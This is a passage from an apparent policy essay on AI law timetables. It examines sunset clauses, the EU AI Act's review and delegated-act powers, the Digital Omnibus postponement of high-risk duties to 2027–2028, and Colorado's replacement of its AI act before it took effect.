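Expiry suits some parts of an AI law better than others. A computing threshold, such as the 10²⁶ operations in Executive Order 14110, may become outdated as training methods improve, so it makes sense to reconsider it every few years. The duty to report dangerous test results may stay useful much longer. If the whole law expires at once, a dispute over the threshold can block renewal and end the reporting duty too. A drafter could instead require a new vote on the threshold and keep the old threshold in force until that vote succeeds. This protects the duty but removes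 much of the pressure to update the threshold.

A sunset clause can provide some protection against accidental lapses without making the law permanent. Section 702's transition rules kept existing orders in effect for up to a year. For a safeguard such as incident reporting, a single automatic six-month extension would give legislators time to settle an unrelated dispute that was holding up renewal. The extension should happen only once, because otherwise the law would continue by default and opponents would again have to win a vote to end it.

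For safeguards against very severe harm, even this may be too risky. In the earlier example, q had to be almost fourteen times r. The sunset clause in the first calculation ended 94% of bad laws and 27% of good ones, so q was only about 3.5 times r. A legislature might therefore prefer to keep the safeguard in force and require regular reviews, as the European Union did with parts of its AI Act.

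## Review clauses and postponement in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 without an expiry date. Its review clauses require officials to re-examine the law at set times, but it stays in force meanwhile. The act also lets officials update some parts without passing a new law. Officials had barely used these tools when lawmakers passed an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. On 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply, it postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Colorado also replaced its own AI act before businesses had to comply with it.

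In both places, lawmakers had left a gap between enacting the law and applying it. The EU's bans on the most harmful practices applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, from August 2025. Duties for high-risk systems were to follow in two stages. Those for the uses listed in Annex III, which cover eight areas including hiring, law enforcement and access to essential services, were due in August 2026. Those for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, were due in August 2027.

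### The scheduled reviews

Article 112 sets the timetable for reviews, given in full on the European Commission's *Article 112* page. Every year the Commission, the EU's executive, must assess whether to change the Annex III list or the bans in Article 5. By 2 August 2028 it must consider whether Annex III needs new areas and whether the AI Office, the Commission's own supervisory body, has enough power. It must report on the whole act by 2 August 2029 and assess the act's enforcement by 2 August 2031.

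Each review is triggered by a date and carried out by the Commission. Under Article 112(10), the Commission must propose amendments "if necessary", but the act stays as it is unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both agree to them. Article 112 sets no penalty for a late review, so the Commission can miss a deadline without putting the act at risk.

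### Updating the act without a new law

The Commission can change some details itself by "delegated act", a rule it writes within limits set by the law. Article 7(1) lets it add a use to Annex III if the use falls within one of the eight areas and poses at least as much risk as those already listed. Article 7(3), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets it remove a use only if it shows that the use no longer poses significant risks and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection.

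The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change that figure as training methods and hardware improve.

Article 97 governs the Commission's powers to adopt delegated acts, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, restates its main terms. A delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend to six. Either can also revoke the Commission's powers.

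| Tool | Trigger | Decider | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (Article 112) | Set dates | The Commission reports; Parliament and the Council must both agree to amend the act | The act stays as it is |
| High-risk list (Article 7) | The Commission finds that a use meets the conditions | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The list stays the same until the Commission acts; its change then takes effect |
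| Model threshold (Article 51(3)) | New technology makes the threshold outdated | The same | The same |
| Renewal of the powers (Article 97(2)) | The end of each five-year term, first in August 2029 | Parliament or the Council | The Commission keeps its powers |
| Revocation (Article 97(3)) | None; possible at any time | Parliament or the Council | The Commission keeps its powers |

Revoking a power does not undo what the Commission has already done with it. If the Commission wrongly removed hiring tools from Annex III and nobody objected in time, Parliament could revoke the power to prevent further removals but could not restore hiring tools by itself. The EU treaties also make it harder for Parliament to object by requiring a majority of all its members, 361 out of 720, rather than of those who vote.

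During the first annual review, one member state asked whether therapy chatbots should count as high-risk, and others who were consulted raised the use of AI in debt collection. The Commission thought that debt collection could fall within two of the existing areas, which would let it add that use by delegated act under Article 7. Most therapy chatbots did not fit any listed use. If they also fall outside all eight areas, the Commission cannot add them, and Parliament and the Council would have to amend the act to cover them.

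The Digital Omnibus seems to have postponed this correction power along with the duties. Article 7 is in the part of the act that now starts in December 2027, and the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the new dates on its *Article 7* page. But the power's five-year term began in August 2024, so the Commission now has 20 months to use it before the first renewal, instead of the original 36. Lawmakers exempted only one paragraph of Article 6 from the delay and could have exempted Article 7 too, which suggests that the power is delayed, although a lawyer might argue that it already exists because Article 97 grants it from 2024. The power to change the model threshold is unaffected.

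### How the delay came about

On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. They complained of unclear and overlapping regulations. They wanted the pause to start "before key obligations enter into force", according to TechRepublic's *EU Will Not Delay AI Act By Two Years*.

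Several governments also wanted a pause. The next day, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that there would be "no grace period" and "no pause" because the law set the deadlines (Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025)). In September, an official told members of Parliament that an overall moratorium was "not on the table" (Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025)). On 19 November, less than five months after Regnier's statement, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

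The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) explains that member states had been late to designate national authorities and the bodies that check products, and that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the act. For a tool that ranks job applicants, a standard might specify how to test for bias and which records to keep. Without standards, each company has to work out for itself what the law requires, which is hardest for small ones.

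These were real obstacles. On 20 May 2026, 74 days before the duties were due to apply, the Commission still had not finished its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. But the Commission and the member states were responsible for much of the missing preparation and had considerable influence over whether to postpone the law. If officials can obtain a delay by preparing late, they have less reason to prepare on time.

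The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the changes "technical in nature". It estimated savings of roughly €297 million to €433 million from the whole package and expected no change in the act's effect on fundamental rights. That expectation is hard to accept for the delay itself, since a job applicant whom a biased tool rejects in 2027 loses the protection that the original timetable would have given.

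The Commission wanted the start of the Annex III duties to depend on the missing standards. The duties would have begun six months after it confirmed that enough support was available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, and for Annex III they used the Commission's latest date. This gives companies certainty, but the rules can no longer start sooner if the standards are ready early. The preamble also includes a non-binding instruction that the Commission have the support ready in time, "to avoid further delays".

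The duties would have applied on 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled, if lawmakers had failed to agree. Supporters of the delay therefore had to win votes in both institutions, which they did on 16 and 29 June. The text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

### What else the Digital Omnibus changed

Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The Digital Omnibus clarifies that if a company has sold one unit by then, it can keep selling the same model. A company that launches an applicant-ranking tool in November 2027 would have had to comply from the first sale under the original timetable, but can now sell the unchanged design indefinitely without complying. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.) Many AI products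 change often enough to lose this exemption, but for the others, the 16-month delay could remove the duties permanently.

Other amendments made the act stricter in some places and looser in others.

| Subject | Change |
|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | New bans from 2 December 2026 on AI systems meant to produce either, or lacking reasonable safeguards against it |
| AI training for staff | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge |
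| Systems in high-risk areas that their makers judge not to be high-risk | Makers must still register them, but with less information |
| AI in machinery | Separate machinery rules will cover it, with equivalent requirements due by August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Makers of systems sold before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply |
| AI Office | Sole supervisor of most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, with powers to inspect and fine |

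The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission wanted to abolish the registration duty in the third row but that lawmakers kept it. Without that duty, a company that wrongly classifies its own product as harmless would be hard to find.

The Digital Omnibus also gives the Commission a new power to limit duties for AI in products where another EU law protects people equally well. The Commission must use this power by August 2027, subject to the same objections and revocation as its other powers.

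### What the scheduled review contributed

*AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had missed the August 2025 deadline for the first annual review. The Commission sent its findings to Parliament and the Council on 20 May 2026, six months after proposing the delay and four weeks before Parliament's vote.

For its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission consulted member states, gathered 547 responses from companies, campaigners and others, and examined 3,791 reported AI incidents, about 30% of which were relevant enough to study closely. Most member states saw no need for changes yet. The Commission found one clear gap in the existing bans, which did not cover AI systems that make sexual deepfakes of real people or child sexual abuse material. It marked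 other subjects for monitoring, including therapy chatbots, debt collection and political disinformation.

This finding supported the new bans, and the preamble to the Digital Omnibus cites the review duty in explaining them. But Bertuzzi had reported in March that lawmakers and governments were already pressing for such bans, and that the Commission had confirmed the gap in a letter to the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky. The review probably strengthened a case that others had made. It played no part in justifying the delay, because an annual review covers only the two lists, not the timetable.

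The Commission also acknowledged that it had little experience to examine. The high-risk duties had not started, and although the bans had applied for 15 months, the rules for enforcing them would not apply until August 2026. Ordinary legislation therefore postponed the duties before anyone could review how they worked. The legislation also avoided the limits on the Act's built-in tools. To remove a single use from the high-risk list, the Commission would have had to show that protection would not fall, but Parliament and the Council could suspend the duties for the whole list without showing this.

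Lawmakers did not move the later reviews, so those will now have less experience to draw on.

| Review due | Months of Annex III duties by then: original plan | Now | Months of Annex I duties by then: original plan | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2028 | 24 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 August 2029 | 36 | 20 | 24 | 12 |
| 2 August 2031 | 60 | 44 | 48 | 36 |

Even these figures may be overestimates. The Commission closed its consultation for the first review in July 2025, ten months before it reported. If it works at the same speed for the review due in August 2028, it will stop collecting evidence in October 2027, two months before the Annex III duties begin. The EU could fix this by moving the review dates or by publishing early data on complaints and compliance.

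### Colorado replaces its act before it applies

Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as decisions on jobs, housing and health care. Businesses would have had to run risk-management programmes, assess each system's impact every year and take care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

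| When | What happened | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Polis signed the act | February 2026 |
| 2025 special session | Legislators could agree only on a later date | 30 June 2026 |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 |

According to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026), Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Department of Justice joined a lawsuit claiming that the Colorado AI Act was unconstitutional, and a federal court stayed enforcement in April 2026. A working group that included legislators and the offices of the governor and attorney general had meanwhile tried to find a compromise.

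Colorado's replacement bill covers automated systems that "materially influence" important decisions. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the bill drops the duty to prevent discrimination, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* says it does not require impact assessments or risk-management programmes. People still have a right to be notified. The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the bill removes many important safety and testing requirements.

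As enacted, the replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. In December 2026, 31 months after Polis signed the original Colorado act, businesses therefore had no duties under either version. Unlike Executive Order 14110, which lasted more than a year, the original act produced no record of how it worked.

### The case that postponement corrects a bad timetable

A legislature that sets a start date two years ahead is guessing how long the preparations will take. If they take longer, enforcing the date punishes companies for failing to follow instructions that do not exist yet. Large companies can pay lawyers to manage the uncertainty, but a firm with ten employees may stop selling in Europe. Correcting the timetable is also cheaper before companies have built their compliance systems, which is Collingridge's argument for acting early.

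Much of what happened in the EU fits this account. The chief executives asked for a two-year pause that would include general-purpose models. They got 16 months for Annex III and 12 for Annex I, while the rules for general-purpose models began on schedule. Lawmakers kept most of the high-risk duties, refused to abolish registration and added two bans. Opponents of the act would probably have weakened it more if they had controlled the process.

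### The case that the gap gives opponents time to undo a law

Companies have the most to gain from fighting a law before they have paid to comply with it. Suppose compliance costs a company €700,000 to set up and €100,000 a year for three years. Repealing the law before the company has spent anything would save it €1 million. Once it has paid the set-up cost, repeal would save it at most €300,000. Some companies may then come to support the law, because new competitors must pay the same costs.

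By contrast, the people a law protects cannot use it to correct a mistake in a benefits decision or learn why a landlord's software rejected them until it applies. Until then, the law lacks the political feedback that Levinson describes, in which people defend an arrangement because they benefit from it.

Before a law applies, legislators have reasonable evidence about whether people are ready for it, but almost none about whether it works. A company can estimate the cost of an impact assessment in advance, for example, but nobody can count the discrimination it would prevent. This evidence can justify postponing a law's duties, but it gives much weaker support for removing them.

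Colorado fits this account better than the EU does. Its legislators first changed only the start date, then used the extra months to negotiate a replacement with fewer duties. But the governor had asked for changes when signing the original, so this was partly a planned reconsideration, and legislators may have concluded that the original was too burdensome whatever its start date. The court's stay would also have delayed any test of the original, even without a replacement.

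### Evidence that would tell the two apart

The clearest test of the delay will come on 2 December 2027, when the Annex III duties are due to begin. If the standards are ready and the duties begin as written, the delay will look like a correction. If the standards are ready and lawmakers postpone or weaken the duties anyway, missing standards were probably not the main reason for the delay. If lawmakers postpone the duties again because the standards are still late, the cause will be harder to judge. The standards could have been difficult to finish, or people could have made too little effort because they expected another extension.

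A regulator could also check how companies use the extra time by asking a sample of them every six months how many staff work on compliance and how many of their systems they have tested. If the companies that asked for more time do almost nothing until late 2027, they probably wanted to avoid the duties rather than prepare for them.

Some duties need no technical standard. Article 26(7), for example, requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, yet the Digital Omnibus postponed this duty with the rest. The best defence of the delay is that employers could not be sure which systems counted as high-risk until the Commission published its guidelines. If so, simple duties could have started a few months after the guidelines appeared, without waiting for every standard.

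Two laws cannot establish a pattern. A researcher could collect several dozen laws that had at least a year between enactment and application, and compare how many duties survived in the laws that legislators postponed and in those that started on time. Bad laws are more likely to be both postponed and weakened, so a simple comparison would make postponement look more harmful than it is. Laws delayed for unrelated reasons, such as an election or a pandemic, would give a fairer test. If those laws also lost more of their duties than laws that started on time, the delay itself would be a likely cause.
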